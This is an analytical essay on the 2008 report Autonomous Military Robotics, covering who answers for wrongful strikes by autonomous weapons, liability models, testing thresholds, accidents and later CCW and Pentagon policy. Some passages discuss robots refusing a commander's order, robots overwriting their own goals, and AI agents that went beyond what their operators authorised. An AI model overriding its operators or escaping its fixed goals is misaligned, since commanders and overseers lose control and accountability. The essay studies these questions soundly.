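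The argument applies only to weapons that really choose their own targets. Sparrow accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were much like long-range artillery, where an officer knows that some shells will land off target and answers for the decision to fire. He thinks this comparison fails once a weapon makes its own choices. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make choices that their commanders don't control but are too young to take the blame for them. He expected robots to stay in this position, between a tool and a responsible agent, for the foreseeable future.

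### The reply: a robot with a "slave morality"

Lin and colleagues first try an analogy. Parents may bring up a child from infancy to be a soldier, and the army may accept the grown child as a volunteer, so it might seem equally acceptable to train a robot for war. They raise the obvious objection that the child will develop free will and the robot will not, and move on to what they call a simpler solution:

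1. Someone is morally responsible for an act only if he is free to choose his own goals. The report takes this idea of freedom from Kant.
2. A military robot has a "slave morality". It may choose its means, but other people set its goals and it cannot change them.
3. The robot is therefore not morally responsible for what it does. It is a tool.
4. People answer for the tools they choose. According to the report, both ethics and military law accept this.
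5. The commander chose to use the robot and could have chosen not to.
6. The commander therefore answers for the robot's crimes. The exception is a crime caused by deliberate misprogramming or faulty manufacture that he did not know about, for which the programmer or manufacturer answers.

The report does not use "slave morality" in Nietzsche's better-known sense of a morality that prizes humility and pity.

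Sparrow could accept the first three steps, because he also thought that nobody could blame the machine. Lin and colleagues write as if this undermines his objection, but his objection depends on it. Their reply therefore rests on the claim about tools.

That claim is plausible for a rifle, but an autonomous robot is more like a guard dog, which makes its own choices. The owner usually has to pay for a bite, but a court will not normally convict him of a crime unless he set the dog on someone or was reckless with it. "Answering for" a tool can mean accepting the consequences of having used it or being guilty of whatever it does. The report's statement that the commander is "rightly to blame for any crimes his robotic slave chooses to commit" relies on the second meaning, but the principle about tools supports only the first.

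Sparrow and the report also discuss somewhat different robots. Sparrow describes future machines that can form and revise their own "desires", "beliefs" and "values". The report's solution is partly to avoid building such machines. That is sensible, but Sparrow's problem can also arise with a less sophisticated robot if it selects targets in ways its commander does not control.

### What a commander can foresee

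Lin and colleagues consider robots that learn. They divide the program into two parts and let the robot revise only one. The other contains the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The robot can then learn better ways of reaching its goals without acquiring new ones. They conclude that learning does not move responsibility from the commander to the robot.

This doesn't address Sparrow's view that a robot's learning makes it unfair to blame the commander, whether or not anyone blames the robot. *Autonomous Military Robotics* itself says that nobody can predict with reasonable certainty what a learning robot will learn, and *Robots in War* (2009), a shorter version of the report, repeats the point.

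The best defence of the report is that a commander can foresee a risk without foreseeing a particular act. Suppose tests show that a robot makes one wrongful attack in every 2,000 engagements, and a commander uses it in 400. The chance of at least one wrongful attack is 1 − (1 − 1/2000)^400, or about 18%. The commander knows roughly how likely it is that someone will die, even though he can't know who, so he can fairly answer for taking that risk, much as an artillery officer can.

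But the calculation depends on the robot behaving in the field as it did in the tests. If it keeps learning after delivery, the tested error rate may no longer apply, and the commander may have no way to find out the new one. So the defence works much better for a robot whose learning stops before deployment, which the report does not require.

Bekey, who co-wrote the report, later treated a very similar question as open. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Self-learning Robots* (2017), he and the philosopher Shannon Vallor write that even well-trained networks will occasionally produce outputs that nobody foresaw. They ask who is responsible for a catastrophic error that programmers did not introduce and could not specifically have predicted. They name lawmakers, manufacturers, individual scientists and insurers among the candidates for preventing or limiting such losses, and call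 for a public conversation about how to share the burden. They insist that humans are always morally accountable for machines they have deliberately designed, but they don't say which humans. The chapter is not a retraction, since its main examples are cars and medical systems, which have no commanding officer, but it does make the report's claim to have solved the problem look too confident.

### Fixed goals and learned means

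The reply also works only if the robot's goals stay fixed. Lin and colleagues use "rampancy" for an AI that overwrites its own programming, especially its most basic goals, and say that engineers must never let it happen. They argue that a rampant robot would be dangerous and would also take over moral responsibility from its commander, because it would have set its own goals.

The second part of this doesn't follow. A fault could change a robot's goals without enabling it to reason about what they should be. The robot would no longer have a slave morality, but it would not be a moral agent either. Nobody would have chosen its new goals, so the commander's responsibility would be harder to establish, and the robot could not be held responsible in his place.

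A less dramatic problem is that learning can change how a robot applies a rule without changing the rule. An engineer can lock the instruction "never attack a civilian" in protected memory, but the robot still has to decide who is a civilian. If most of the men it has seen carrying long objects beside a road were fighters, it may classify all such men as fighters. On the report's account, the robot has only learned about means, but a farmer carrying a pipe is no safer than if it had deleted the rule.

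Neural networks make the division harder still. As Vallor and Bekey explain, training adjusts the numerical strength of the connections in a network until its outputs are close to the desired ones. This process does not store goals separately from the rest of the network. An engineer can add a fixed check like Arkin's ethical governor, but the check may depend on another network to identify what is in front of the robot. By 2026 AI developers had reported software agents going beyond what their operators had authorised. Engineers would therefore have to demonstrate that the report's assumption holds for each system.

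### A robot that refuses an order

Lin and colleagues write that a properly programmed robot "literally could not disobey orders intentionally" and could disobey only by mistake. This, they argue, is why "only following orders" is a poor excuse for a Nazi soldier, who could have refused, but a good one for a robot.

Twelve pages earlier, the report counts refusal among the robot's advantages. It says a robot programmed never to violate the laws of war would refuse an immoral order, "unlike human soldiers who are trained to unfailingly follow all orders". This is unfair to soldiers, who have a legal duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders. The passage also seems to contradict the claim that the robot cannot disobey.

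The two claims are compatible if the robot's instructions have a fixed ranking, with the laws of war first, the rules of engagement second and the commander's order last. A robot that refuses an unlawful order is then obeying a higher-ranked instruction. The report describes slave morality as simply serving whoever is in command, but this robot also serves the people who wrote and installed the rules. If it carries out an unlawful order it should have refused, the commander can say he relied on the safeguard, and some of the blame moves to its designers.

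In a harder example from the report, a commander orders a robot to attack a house known to shelter insurgents. The robot's sensors can see through walls and detect many children inside. Its rules require it to minimise civilian casualties, so it refuses. As far as the commander knows, her order is legitimate. Lin and colleagues ask, but don't settle, whether she or the robot should prevail and who would be responsible for what happens next. They also leave open whether allowing robots to refuse would give human soldiers more room to do the same.

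It would be reasonable to have the robot hold its fire and report the children. The officer could then wait, cancel the attack, or decide that it was still lawful, since the law allows some attacks that will kill civilians. If she ordered the attack to go ahead, she could no longer say that she didn't know about the children. If she held off but the sensors were wrong, and the insurgents escaped and killed a patrol the next day, she would have made a reasonable decision on bad information, as she might after a false report from a human scout.

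This procedure needs a radio link and enough time to use it, but armies want autonomy partly for situations where they have neither. The procedure also needs some way to override the robot, and the report lists unauthorised overrides by a rogue officer as a separate danger.

### One wrongful strike under five legal models

The report's legal chapter, to which the consultant Peter Asaro contributed, examines existing law for precedents. It distinguishes civil law, which makes people pay for harm, from criminal law, which punishes them for wrongdoing.

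An invented case makes the models easier to compare. An army buys a ground robot to guard a road. At dusk, its software classifies the irrigation pipes that three farmers are carrying as rocket launchers, and the robot fires on the farmers and kills them. The camera works badly in low light, but the commander knew only that the robot had passed its tests.

Under the law of negligence, the families would try to show that the manufacturer had failed in a duty. If it knew that the software confused pipes with weapons at dusk and said nothing, it failed in its duty to warn. If it didn't know, the families could still argue that it was careless, since anyone selling a robot to guard roads should expect it to operate at dusk. The company might reply that it tested as thoroughly as its competitors did. Lin and colleagues call this the "industry standard defense" and point out that it doesn't establish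 what good practice would be. They want the robotics industry to make such standards a priority. If the manual had warned against use in low light, much of the responsibility would shift to the army for ignoring the warning.

A court can also divide liability, which suits robots well because their failures often have several causes. If it found the software company 50% responsible, the camera maker 20% and the army 30%, they would owe $150,000, $60,000 and $90,000 on damages of $300,000. Where the law imposes joint and several liability, the families could collect the whole sum from any one of them. Criminal guilt can't be divided this way, because a court can't convict someone of a percentage of a crime.

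Lin and colleagues don't discuss how far civil law applies on a battlefield. In the United States, federal law bars claims against the government arising from its forces' combatant activities in wartime. The Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) also protects a contractor that follows reasonably precise, government-approved specifications and warns the government of known dangers. The families might therefore never get an American court to consider the percentages.

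Under the law of agency, which covers people such as talent agents and estate agents, responsibility would fall on the person on whose behalf the robot acted. A client is bound by a contract that his agent signs for him, and the report suggests that whoever gives a robot permission to act should likewise be responsible for its actions. In the case of the farmers, that would be the commander or the army. The report proposes a law to make this responsibility explicit, drafted so that it neither discourages people from owning robots nor excuses manufacturers for poor designs. But it notes an exception where the agent is guilty of misconduct, which could apply here because the commander authorised attacks on fighters and the robot killed farmers. When a human agent goes beyond his authority, the injured party can pursue the agent, but that isn't possible when the agent is a robot.

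Quasi-persons are people to whom the law gives only some of the usual rights and duties. A child, for example, can't sign a contract but is still protected by the law against murder. Children and people with severe mental impairments also carry less responsibility for what they do. Lin and colleagues expect the law to treat some robots this way well before it treats any as full persons. If a court gave the robot a reduced share of responsibility for the farmers' deaths, someone would still have to carry the rest, and the report does not say who. Sparrow used children's partial responsibility to explain the same gap. The law on child soldiers offers a way forward. Recruiting children under 15 is a war crime, whatever they go on to do, and states could similarly make it a crime to deploy a robot that is unfit for its task.

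The last model is the corporation, which courts can punish even though it has, in the words of an English Lord Chancellor, "no soul to damn and no body to kick". Fines work on companies because companies exist to make money. Lin and colleagues observe that a robot does have a body to kick, but kicking it would not reform it or deter other robots. Destroying it would resemble putting down a dangerous animal, which prevents further harm without punishing anyone. Sparrow sets a stricter condition, that a robot's suffering would count as punishment only if we would owe the robot something on discovering that it was innocent. If robots met that condition, an army would have as much reason to worry about losing them as about losing its soldiers, which would defeat the purpose of sending robots.

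The corporate model gives no way to punish the robot, but it does apply to the robot's manufacturer. If the manufacturer had hidden the robot's failures in tests at dusk, prosecutors might charge the company or its managers with fraud or criminal negligence.

Near the end of the report, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that naming the commander "may oversimplify matters". If inadequate testing let a design problem through, perhaps a procurement officer or the manufacturer should be responsible, and they say more work is needed to clarify the law. These concessions are hard to reconcile with their earlier claim to have solved the problem of responsibility. The exception for faulty manufacture could be stretched to cover poor testing, but commanders rarely know about software defects, so a broad exception would excuse them in most of the cases that matter. The later passage is the better account,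 but it leaves several people who might answer for what happened to the farmers and no rule for choosing among them.

### Later replies to Sparrow

Champagne and Tonkens defend a version of the report's answer in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*. They agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war, and propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a robot does. This deals with the complaint that the commander never agreed to answer for choices he did not control. It would be less fair if a general could order a captain to accept responsibility. Voluntary acceptance also doesn't make someone guilty, just as an innocent man doesn't become a murderer by offering to serve a murderer's sentence.

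Armies already divide responsibility among the people who set policy, give orders and carry them out. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that the same system can handle autonomous weapons. His view is closer to the report's later doubts than to its earlier focus on one officer. Under his approach, part of the blame for what happened to the farmers could fall on whoever approved a robot that could not see at dusk.

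Others reject the middle region between tools and moral agents. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a paper in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, argues that Sparrow's case against autonomous weapons presupposes an incoherent idea of them. Waser (2013) similarly distinguishes tools, which have no intent, from entities with goals of their own, and criticizes the Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons for overlooking this difference. Bryson (2010), in *Robots should be slaves*, argues that people own robots completely and determine their goals, directly or indirectly, so nobody should give robots moral or legal responsibility. Her position is very close to the report's, though she may have reached it independently. Petersen's *Designing People to Serve*, a chapter in *Robot Ethics*, a later volume edited by the report's authors, treats robot servants with more unease. It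 begins with the fear that using intelligent robots in this way would be a new form of slavery.

A sharp line between tools and agents would remove the gap in responsibility, but only by definition. A commander who sends out a robot he can't predict is in the same practical position whether it is classed as a tool or an agent.

*Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in The Gradient, responds to the claim that nobody could properly be punished for what an autonomous robot does. It argues that whether a robot could be punished depends on why it is reasonable to punish humans. If the purpose is to change future behaviour, a robot that responds to correction might qualify, and the report also noted that machine learning could serve some of the aims of reform and deterrence. Present machines do not qualify if punishment is meant to give wrongdoers what they deserve.

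Sparrow later softened part of his position. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he argued that the ethical case for letting weapons choose targets, at least in certain restricted settings, was stronger than critics had usually admitted. He still had moral objections to the weapons, based on respect for the people they would kill.

### Command responsibility

Military law can already hold commanders responsible for crimes they did not commit personally. The statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, makes a military commander liable for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

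The doctrine of command responsibility fits robots badly. It assumes that a subordinate has committed a crime, but a robot that lacks intent cannot commit one, and a commander cannot punish a robot. Human Rights Watch (2019) told states that fully autonomous weapons would therefore create a gap in individual criminal responsibility.

The report avoids this difficulty by treating the robot as the commander's tool, which makes the attack his own act. A prosecutor then has to prove the commander's state of mind. He is guilty of a war crime if he sent the robot out expecting it to kill farmers, but probably not if he had good reason to trust it. Recklessness falls between these two cases, and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it as sufficient for guilt in some attacks on civilians. According to *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, the legal scholar Neha Jain has surveyed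 the doctrines that could cover the cases in between.

Perhaps nobody is guilty of killing the farmers. The same would be true if a careful soldier had mistaken the pipes for rocket launchers, since an honest and reasonable mistake is not a war crime. This weakens Sparrow's argument, because wars already include many wrongful deaths for which no individual deserves punishment. Sparrow replies that such accidents are regrettable exceptions, and that a weapon is unethical if it typically leaves nobody responsible. He is right to worry about cases like the surrendering soldiers. A human pilot who bombed them would be a criminal, but if a robot bombs them and no human intended it, the law may treat the killing as an accident. The state would still owe reparations under international law, because states are responsible for what their armed forces do.

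### What states have agreed

States have agreed on part of the answer. In November 2019, the members of the CCW, the UN weapons convention, endorsed guiding principles on autonomous weapons by consensus, according to the Arms Control Association. Under one of these principles, "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained". PAX's *Convergence* (2019) records that this wording dates from 2018, when the draft gave the reason that accountability cannot be transferred to machines.

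The principles are not binding. The version printed by SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, says they are "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Article 36 (2019), a British campaign group, noted that they were almost the same as the 2018 list, with one paragraph added.

Like the report, the principle rules out blaming the robot, but nothing connects the two. According to the summary of the 2019 talks, many delegates stressed that only humans can comply with the laws of war, a simpler reason than Kant's theory of freedom. The principle also doesn't specify which human is responsible, which was the difficult part of Sparrow's question.

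Later texts spread responsibility more widely. The CCW expert group's *Rolling Text* (December 2025 draft) says that states, parties to a conflict and individuals all remain responsible, and that this should be considered across a weapon's entire life cycle. *Human Responsibility Retained*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, describes a similar American position, in which accountability stays with commanders, operators and those who design or approve the weapon. This is much closer to the doubts raised late in the report than to its rule that the commander is responsible.

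Governments disagree about whether putting this into practice requires new law. Reuters reported in March 2026 that some states, including Russia and the United States, thought existing law was enough and opposed new binding rules, while others wanted rules to close what they saw as gaps in accountability. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the experts that month that people can be meaningfully accountable only if they have meaningful control over the weapon. In September, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep a paragraph of the draft that calls for oversight by a "responsible chain of command".

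The draft answers Sparrow most directly by limiting the weapons themselves. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2026), it would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. It would also require autonomous weapons to operate predictably and traceably. An officer would then break the rule by deploying a robot that had kept learning in ways nobody could check. A court could judge him for that decision without having to show that he intended what the robot did. If the robot kept a usable record, investigators could find out whether the farmers died because of the software, the camera or the order to work at dusk.

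The rule was still a draft at the end of 2026. *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), in the Pakistani newspaper The News, reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments at the CCW's conference that November. According to A News, the government experts may still recommend making their instrument a binding protocol.

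## How safe a robot must be before it is deployed

The robot that killed the three farmers had passed its tests, and someone had decided that passing them made it safe enough to guard a road. Lin and colleagues devote a chapter to how an army should make that decision. They define risk as the probability of harm. Since no activity is perfectly safe, they define safety as relative freedom from risk. They also want to separate the real danger of armed robots from the public's fear of them.

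War complicates the usual way of assessing risk because armies intend their weapons to endanger people. The chapter therefore uses five factors from the ethicist Joseph DesJardins: whether people consent to the risk, whether they know what they are consenting to, who they are, how serious the harm would be and how likely it is. It then discusses who should decide whether a risk is acceptable.

### Why civilians' consent doesn't settle it

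People usually object more to a risk that others impose on them than to one they choose. The report's example is second-hand smoke, which is more objectionable than smoking even though it is less dangerous. A civilian who lives near an armed robot has not consented to the risk either, and one might expect that to count heavily against using the robot.

Lin and colleagues conclude that a military does not need informed consent from the people its robots put at risk. Enemy soldiers have no right to know which weapons they face, since surprise is a lawful tactic. An army's own soldiers have no right to safety from its weapons either, though commanders must keep the danger low. The laws of war require an attacker to limit harm to civilians but, on the report's reading, give civilians no right to know how much danger they are in. The report adds that explaining the risk in detail to an enemy population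 could well look like terrorism. If robots made fewer mistakes than soldiers, as Arkin expected, civilians would be safer even though no one had asked for their consent.

Autonomous Military Robotics is probably right that civilians' consent can't be a condition of deploying a robot. No army asks a town's permission before it brings up artillery, and a rule that demanded consent would prohibit nearly every weapon. But the report moves quickly from what the law doesn't require to what is morally acceptable, and it understates the law. The law requires an attacker to give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. The report later says that an army may post sentry robots around a perimeter only if everyone knows that the robots will treat trespassers as enemies. Telling civilians about the robots can therefore help keep them alive,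 even if they have no power to refuse the deployment.

The size of the risk matters more for civilians because they don't choose it. Lin and colleagues write that the safety standard for non-combatants is "likely to be quite high". They then set it at matching human soldiers or doing better, a standard they called low in their introduction.

### How bad, how likely, and who decides

To judge how serious a risk is, the report borrows from the law on proportionality. Soldiers already accept that the enemy may kill them, so Lin and colleagues see no objection in principle to a robot that kills, but they would condemn an automated torture device because soldiers do not have to accept torture. They also hold that a robot should cause no more death than the military aim requires.

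The probability of a harm is separate from its severity. A ten-kilometre asteroid could wipe out humanity, but it is very unlikely to hit Earth. Lin and colleagues ask what probability of serious, moderate or mild harm from a robot would be acceptable, but they give no figures.

*Autonomous Military Robotics* considers three ways of deciding whether a robot is safe enough to deploy. The first is to leave the decision to each soldier's honest judgment. The report rejects this because people's attitudes to risk vary so much and because the civilians in danger would have no say. The second is to ask what a fair and informed member of the relevant community would think. According to the report, a robot probably could not make this kind of judgment in the field, and if it couldn't, a human operator would have to stay in control. A "kill switch" would not be enough, since the operator would use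 it only after something had gone wrong. The report chooses the third, an objective standard that requires evidence or expert testimony about the danger, partly on the grounds that people are bad at estimating risk. It also predicts that a robot may soon judge immediate dangers better than an operator thousands of miles away.

Evidence can show how often a robot attacks the wrong people, but not what rate is acceptable. Lin and colleagues partly concede this when they call acceptable risk in part a social construction, and they suggest a survey of what Americans have believed about it. Such a survey would leave out the Iraqis and Afghans, who made up most of the people living near American robots in 2008.

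### The first-generation problem

The objective standard also runs into the first-generation problem. If a new armed robot's errors come to light only in use, some may be discovered and fixed only after they have killed someone. Software companies face a milder version of this problem when customers find bugs that testers missed and the company sends out a patch.

The report proposes a long period of testing in stages. Engineers would begin in artificial surroundings with no people present and put the robot through realistic, varied and increasingly difficult tests. It would meet civilians only at the end, after a safety inspection. Lin and colleagues call rigorous testing and a gradual rollout a "moral minimum". They think deploying the robot is clearly acceptable once the tests indicate that its mistakes are, on average, no worse than a typical soldier's.

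*Autonomous Military Robotics* also suggests using robots first in "kill boxes", areas of heavy fighting where the rules of engagement are looser and civilians have presumably fled, as a training ground. Robots would meet real combat conditions there, but the plan drops the condition that early tests take place away from people. The presumption that civilians have fled is also doubtful, because the old, the sick and the poor often cannot leave.

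In the chapter on risk, Lin and colleagues claim that extensive tests will resolve worries about unpredictable behaviour. Seven pages later, they write that it is difficult, if not impossible, to certify any robot as free of errors. Battlefields differ from test grounds, and no one can run millions of lines of code through every possible use. The later passage is more believable, but it doesn't defeat their proposal, which requires only that the robot make no more mistakes than a soldier.

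### What 3,000 clean trials would prove

The figures here give a rough estimate of how much testing this comparison would take. They are illustrative, because there is no agreed error rate for soldiers.

If soldiers wrongly attack someone in 1 engagement in 1,000, a robot with the same error rate would have a 0.999^n chance of completing n independent trials without a wrongful attack. This chance falls below 5% when n reaches ln(0.05)/ln(0.999), or about 3,000. So 3,000 trials without a wrongful attack would give 95% confidence that the robot errs no more often than a soldier. If the robot made one wrongful attack during the tests, the same confidence would require about 4,700 trials in all, and if it made two, about 6,300.

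A robot that erred as often as the soldiers would nearly always fail the 3,000-trial test. One that erred half as often would pass 22% of the time, and one that erred a tenth as often would pass 74%. An army that insisted on strong proof would therefore reject many robots that met the report's threshold. It could instead accept 50% confidence, which would require 693 trials without an error. Lin and colleagues ask for "effective rational confidence" but don't say what level of confidence that means.

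Three thousand trials is a manageable number, especially in a simulator. The trouble lies in the assumptions.

The soldiers' error rate matters most. To measure it, an army would have to count its engagements and judge honestly which attacks were wrong. The robot would need 30,000 trials without an error if the true rate were 1 in 10,000, but only 300 if it were 1 in 100. "Typical" is also vague. A sniper who has watched a house all morning makes different mistakes from a private at a checkpoint with four seconds to decide, and a robot built for checkpoints ought to be compared with the private.

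The trials also have to resemble the robot's actual work. In the case of the farmers, suppose the robot never makes a mistake in daylight but wrongly attacks in 1 of every 50 encounters at dusk. If only 1% of the 3,000 trials take place at dusk, it has about a 55% chance of completing them all without an error. Its average error rate across the test conditions is 1 in 5,000, one-fifth of the soldiers' rate, but an army could send it to guard a road every evening at dusk, when its rate is 1 in 50. Trials that closely resemble one another also add little evidence. If engineers made 3,000 trials by slightly varying 30 scenes, the results would be worth closer to 30 independent trials.

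Software updates cause another problem because, strictly speaking, the 3,000 trials apply only to the version tested. If engineers updated the robot every month and repeated the trials each time, they would need 36,000 trials a year. They could reuse old results if they could show that an update had not changed the relevant behaviour, but this is hard with a neural network because retraining can alter the whole system.

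Comparing average error rates can also miss rare disasters. Suppose that in 10,000 engagements, soldiers make 10 wrongful attacks that kill one civilian each, while a robot makes 5 that each destroy a bus with 30 civilians in it. The soldiers would kill 10 civilians and the robot 150. Lin and colleagues treat seriousness and probability as separate factors, but their threshold doesn't require testers to weigh a mistake by the number of people it kills. Soldiers' mistakes are also mostly independent of one another, whereas a thousand robots running the same software could all make the same mistake at the same time.

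In the report's defence, armies don't put recruits through 3,000 trials before sending them to war, but they have centuries of experience with recruits and none with a new robot. The threshold is a sensible aim, but as a rule for permitting deployment it would also need a measured baseline, a list of the conditions it covers and a limit on the worst outcome.

### The South African gun

Lin and colleagues cite past accidents as a reason for caution. The deadliest was in October 2007, when a South African army weapon they call a "semi-autonomous robotic cannon" malfunctioned, killing nine soldiers and wounding 14. They warn that it would be naive to expect no more such accidents.

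*M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007), the defence minister's statement to parliament, gives the details. Eight anti-aircraft guns stood 20 metres apart in a line at the Lohatla training centre, aimed at ground targets. All were on their manual setting, in which the crew aims the gun and clamps the barrel in place. The gun at the right-hand end jammed and technicians repaired it. When its crew resumed firing, it swung fully to the left and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shells along the line in under a second. Nine soldiers died and 15 were injured.

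The Register (2007) explained that, in normal use, the gun can track an aircraft, fire and reload without human help. People therefore suspected the computer, and ITWeb reported that the army was investigating a possible software glitch.

A board of inquiry rejected this theory in January 2008, eleven months before Lin and colleagues finished their report. The board found that a mechanical part had broken between the gun's hand-drive selector and the gearbox that turns it (Semono 2008, *Lekota*). Investigators found sheared pins in 10 of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The board and the police both ruled out a software fault and human negligence (Engelbrecht 2008, *Software acquitted*). Richard Young, who ran a defence technology company, disputed the finding on negligence, saying that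 end-stops, which keep a gun from turning too far, appeared to be missing.

The army did not publish the full findings, and years later an opposition party was still calling for their release (Politicsweb, *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*). But on the available evidence, no machine decided to fire on those soldiers, so we can't learn from the accident how well robots choose targets.

The gun failure is more useful as evidence about testing. Two days earlier, another unit had fired 500 to 800 rounds from each of eight guns in the same exercise, at least 4,000 in all, without trouble. The guns had been in service since 1991, so this was hardly a first-generation fault. Tests before delivery would not necessarily have caught a pin that wore out later, but a warning about the failure abroad might have helped. The board recommended a redesign and new operational tests. Autonomous Military Robotics proposes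 a similar remedy, but it says little about sharing news of failures between armies that use the same weapon.

### SWORDS behind sandbags

The report also mentions crashes of several unmanned aircraft, including some from the Sri Lanka Air Force. It gives more detail about SWORDS, a remote-controlled ground robot with a machine gun, three of which the US Army sent to Iraq in 2007. Lin and colleagues write that, according to early reports, the robots aimed their guns at friendly soldiers, but that later reports denied this and the full story had apparently not come out.

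The alarming version appeared in The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008). Its source was Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of the programme, but it quotes him as saying only that the gun "started moving when it was not intended to move".

Foster-Miller, the manufacturer, called the story an urban legend. In Danger Room's *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008), its spokeswoman said the robots had moved without a command three times, all before they passed a safety certification in 2006. The causes were a loose wire, a broken solder joint, and a motor that overheated and shut down after two and a half hours on a 45-degree slope, which let the robot slide downhill. The company then duplicated the wiring on every circuit and double-soldered the connections.

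Other accounts don't quite fit this one. Magnuson's *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* reports Fahey's explanation that the turret had moved by itself and that "everybody lost confidence in it", although the gun never fired without an order. Nearly a decade later, Magnuson wrote in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots* that the chassis had moved by itself at a demonstration for senior officers shortly before the robots left for Iraq. That is hard to reconcile with a company timeline that ends in 2006. In a statement quoted in Shay's *Pandora's Box* (2010), the Army admitted that "some technical issues still remain" and said that the robots had done surveillance and guard duty but had not used the gun in combat. None of these officials or company representatives confirmed that a robot aimed at American soldiers. SWORDS is also weak evidence about autonomy, since a person controlled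 the weapon.

The episode does illustrate two of the report's other concerns. Fahey said the Army had developed SWORDS in a hurry to meet an urgent request, without thorough engineering. Lin and colleagues warned about this kind of rush in December 2008. The first-generation problem also appeared in practice. Commanders would not let the robots patrol until they trusted them, so the robots sat in fixed positions, weighed down with sandbags. A Foster-Miller executive complained that an immobile robot might as well be a gun on a tripod, and that the Army could not work out how to use the robots safely without more of them to train with. The Army had wanted 80 more, but nobody built them.

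Fahey feared that one bad accident could hold back armed robots for 10 to 20 years. In this case, a few unexplained movements stopped the programme, even though they caused no casualties.

### Malfunction, capture and hacking

Lin and colleagues discuss how a robot might get out of control. It might learn to act outside its programming, build other robots without the same limits, malfunction, or be hacked. They think self-copying robots are a long way off but hacking is a near-term danger. Unlike earlier weapons, an autonomous robot needs no human operator whom an enemy could attack, so it would be harder to stop if someone turned it against its owners.

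Capture raises a similar concern in *Autonomous Military Robotics*. An enemy usually has to wreck a tank or an aircraft to take it, but might trap a robot intact, then study or reprogram it. The robots of 2008 were easy to overpower. According to *Gun-toting robots*, an article in National Defense magazine, a child with a baseball bat could have defeated a SWORDS robot.

The obvious precautions have drawbacks. An owner could shut down a captured robot with a kill switch, but so could an enemy who learned how the switch worked. A robot that defended itself would be harder to capture, but it would lose much of the safety that comes from holding fire. *Autonomous Military Robotics* also notes that adding robots to a network creates more places where errors can start.

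The report does not settle these trade-offs. It calls a robot that someone could reprogram in prohibited ways a serious risk and a reason to avoid deployment, but it also says that such security problems are common in modern technology. Other technologies can be hacked too, but the consequences are less comparable, because a hacker who takes over an armed robot can control its weapons.

An intelligent opponent also undermines the calculation about trials. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 measures how often a robot errs in the situations its testers chose. An enemy would look for a situation that fools the robot, such as a certain pattern of cloth or an ambulance parked at a certain angle, and keep recreating it. The report recommends tests in complex and hostile environments, but it doesn't propose that anyone play the enemy and try to break the robot.

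### What the Pentagon requires

Four years after the report, the US Department of Defense's policy directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required rigorous checks of hardware and software, and realistic tests both during development and under operational conditions. DefenseScoop (2023) noted the same requirements in the revised directive. The directive's guidelines also require testers to check, after later changes, that the weapon's safety features still work, which partly addresses the problem of changing software.

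One stated purpose of the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is to minimise "the probability and consequences" of failures, the same two factors that the report calls probability and seriousness. Safety engineers have long used both ideas, so the overlap is not evidence that the Pentagon took them from Lin and colleagues, and there is no other public evidence that it did.

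The directive requires a weapon to have shown "appropriate" performance and reliability under realistic conditions, according to the US Department of Defense's announcement of the 2023 version. It doesn't use the report's threshold, set an error rate or compare the weapon with soldiers. The officials who review the weapon decide what counts as appropriate, which avoids the problem of the missing baseline, but outsiders can't tell how strict they are. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding by Congress's research service that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. When civil society groups asked in January 2023 whether any had, an official declined to comment on individual weapons. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added a flowchart for officials and a working group to guide them, but no major new limits.

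The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, published a study of autonomy in June 2016. Popular Science's *Pentagon Study Scrutinizes The Future Of Autonomous Robot War* reported that the study made 28 recommendations, only one of which specifically concerned a robot making a deadly decision. The board wanted the Navy and DARPA to try out a minefield of armed underwater vehicles that could tell warships from fishing boats. The sea is a good place for the staged tests that Lin and colleagues wanted, because engineers can use empty hulls as targets and keep everyone else away. They would find it much harder to reproduce a real fishing fleet, with crews who switch off their lights or drift across the boundary. The 2012 directive exempted mines, so it might not apply to such a vehicle if the vehicle counted as a mine.

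The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, focused on disasters that may not show up in an average. Its *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* examines the potential for catastrophic accidents with weapons that choose their own targets, including how likely people are to lose control of one and what would happen if they did. CNAS's director of studies, Paul Scharre, had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive, according to the introduction to Scharre (2023), his commentary on the revised version.

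CNA, a research organisation that works for the Navy, produced something closer to the report's lists of concerns, but much longer. CNA (2021) collected 565 "risk elements" from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons, and sorted them into 13 categories. The report might be among those documents, but CNA's public summary does not name any. Each element is a question that an official can turn into a contract requirement, and a commander can use the questions as a checklist before an operation. In the case of the farmers, a question about lighting conditions might have kept the robot off the road at dusk. A checklist can't establish how many mistakes are too many, though CNA intended its questions to lead to measurable, testable requirements.

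### Faster adoption in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation cut by about half, to 46 staff. The office independently checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions, and Hegseth's reason was that it duplicated work done elsewhere. The armed services still run their own tests, but they also want the weapons, so the loss of independent testers matters for a safety standard that relies on evidence.

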